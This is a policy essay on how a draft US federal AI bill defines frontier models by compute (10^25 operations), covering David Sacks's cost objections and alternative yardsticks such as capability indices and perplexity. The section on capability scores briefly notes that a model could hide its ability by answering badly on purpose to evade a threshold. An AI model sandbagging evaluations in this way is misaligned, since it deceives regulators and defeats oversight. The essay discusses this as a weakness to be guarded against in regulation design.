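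On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that kept the figure of 10^25. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, then confirmed that the company had shared it with a few congressional offices as a translation of the June ideas into legislative language, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

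David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, objected the next day. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes the start of a post in which he asked whether 10^25 is still the frontier. He thought some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but warned that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

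Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, again called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks put the leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. He warned that smaller firms and independent developers would have to pay for safeguards designed for far stronger systems, a cost that rich companies could absorb more easily. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

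The two sides disagree partly because they have different aims. Sacks's question seems to assume that the law should follow the frontier, in which case a number that matched the leading models in 2023 is now much too low. Anthropic's proposal aims to prevent biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control and dangers from automated AI research. If developers can build models that pose those dangers with less compute each year, a federal threshold below the states' 10^26 makes sense. But Anthropic also describes its target as "the most powerful AI models", which fits the aim of following the frontier.

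Sacks's figure for the leading models may be right for the largest training runs, but it is a poor guide to the most capable models. To get from GPT-4's 2×10^25 in early 2023 to 10^27 by late 2026, the training compute of the largest runs would have to grow about threefold a year, and Epoch AI estimates faster growth than that. A threshold near 10^27 would leave out most of Anthropic's 2026 models. A threshold of 10^25 would cover any that exceeded it, so it would probably increase Anthropic's duties as well as its competitors'.

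Whether a threshold would cost smaller firms money depends on the conditions attached to it. Under the June proposal, a company below both the revenue and the spending line would have no duties, however much compute it used. Anthropic took a similar position in 2025, when it endorsed SB 53 and praised the bill's exemptions for start-ups. Cesar Fernandez, who leads Anthropic's work with state governments, told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a start-up reaching $500 million in revenue, although a few might. Sacks's objection about cost is therefore weak against the June proposal.

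It is stronger against the draft bill. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, describes two tiers of coverage. A "frontier developer" is anyone in interstate or foreign commerce, whatever their size, who has trained or started to train a model with more than 10^25 operations. The bill also contains a $500 million revenue test, which presumably identifies the larger developers with heavier duties, as in California. If so, a start-up that trained a model with 2×10^25 operations would have some duties under the draft but none under the June proposal.

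The way the bill counts compute could widen its reach further. Because a model's total includes its original training run, every fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is above the threshold. If fine-tuning such a model counts as training it, a small company could become a frontier developer by spending a few thousand dollars. Congress could settle this by adding a sentence that says whether fine-tuning counts.

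Sacks's word "eventually" is also partly justified, because a fixed threshold with no size condition would reach smaller and smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. At the illustrative price of $1 an hour for an Nvidia A100, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $22 million if the chips reach 40 percent of their peak speed. If a dollar buys 30 percent more operations each year, the same run costs about $10 million three years later.

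Other federal proposals show that Congress can separate the two questions. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, kept the states' threshold of 10^26 and added a revenue condition even for ordinary frontier developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, uses tiers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, says that any developer above 10^26 would have to provide transparency and incident reports. A developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a published safety framework, a yearly audit and registration.

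Applying the June conditions to every duty in Anthropic's draft would answer Sacks's complaint about cost without changing the 10^25 threshold. It would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model, which matters if the aim is to prevent a fixed level of harm. Someone who shares Anthropic's concerns might prefer to give small developers light duties rather than none.

Many safety advocates attacked the draft from the other side, mainly over issues other than the compute number. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the bill would make it hard to block a dangerous model and would override state safety laws, leaving Congress as the only route to stronger rules. Relying on Congress would be a problem for the threshold too, because a number meant to track a fixed level of danger has to fall every year or so. Stanciuc (2026), in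 *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic has promised to revise the provisions on state law. Cimino also said it was probably time to reconsider the bill's "risk thresholds", but that phrase refers to how much harm counts as catastrophic, not to the compute threshold.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on an approval regime. Liability law needs no compute threshold, because a court looks at a product after it has caused harm. It also imposes little cost on developers of harmless models. But it gives officials no early warning, and a catastrophe could cost far more than the company responsible could pay.

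### Capability scores

Several researchers would rather measure ability directly. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, using the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It estimates an ability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark, so that the expected result is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get half of the available marks. Because the formula depends only on the difference between ability (C) and difficulty (D), adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would change no prediction. Epoch AI therefore had to fix the scale by convention, and set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

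A legal threshold of 150 would mean "about as capable as GPT-5", which is easier to interpret than 10^25 operations. It would also account for better training methods automatically, so the legislature could leave the number alone if it wanted to cover models above a fixed level of general ability. If it wanted to cover only the leading models, it could set the threshold a few points below the best score, but would need to update it regularly.

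As with any test of ability, a developer can only forecast before training whether its model will cross the threshold. Epoch AI also recalculates scores as it adds models and benchmarks, which could move an old model across the threshold without any change to the model. A law could prevent that by naming one version of the index, but developers would then have years to train for its benchmarks. Officials could keep some questions secret and replace them regularly. A model could still hide its ability by answering badly on purpose, and a general index could miss a specialised biological model.

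### Perplexity

OpenAI has suggested a different measure. The Next Web (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on 30 November that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It is the cross-entropy loss in another form:

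perplexity = exp(L)

A loss of 1.8 per token gives a perplexity of about 6, meaning the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on ability would be a minimum perplexity.

Perplexity is easier to predict than most capability scores because loss follows smooth scaling laws. A developer can estimate it from smaller runs and check it throughout training. Better training methods also lower perplexity directly, so no one has to estimate algorithmic efficiency.

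But the figure depends on the text and on how the model divides it into tokens. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage of 1,000 characters, giving a total loss of 450. If the first model uses 250 tokens and the second uses 200, their losses per token are 1.8 and 2.25, and their perplexities are 6.0 and 9.5. A rule would have to specify loss per character, which is 0.45 for both, on text that neither model had seen.

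Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, replied on 4 December in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit based on perplexity would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which does not reward accurate prediction and so can make a model much better at hacking or research while its perplexity stays the same or gets worse.

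Perplexity is also an odd scale for comparing AI with people. Shlegeris and colleagues (2022), in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small models of the time. Those models were far below human ability at most work. A limit set at some distance beyond human perplexity would therefore start from a point that AI passed years ago, and someone would still have to decide how much further was safe.

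| Yardstick | Data needed | Can a developer know its status before training? | Who could manipulate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Results on many benchmarks | Only by forecast | Developers that train for the tests or hide ability |
| Perplexity | Loss on fresh, secret text | Yes, fairly well | Developers that move effort to reinforcement learning |

### Whether a score removes the arbitrary line

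A score that tracks danger better than compute does would answer one part of the charge of arbitrariness, that the law measures the wrong quantity, but it would not supply a discontinuity at which to set the threshold. On an invented benchmark of hacking skill with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an ability of 149 should get 47.5 percent of the marks, one at 150 should get 50 percent, and one at 151 should get 52.5 percent. A threshold at 150 would still be set by fiat, on a scale whose numbers are also a matter of convention.

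Tests of a specific dangerous task measure something closer to the harm, but someone still has to choose numbers for them. A legislature could apply duties to any model that can take over AISI's simulated company network. Whether a model "can" do so depends on how many attempts and tokens the regulator allows. A model that succeeds on average once in 100 attempts would usually fail if given ten attempts, but would usually succeed at least once if given 100. AISI's tests showed that more tokens also help.
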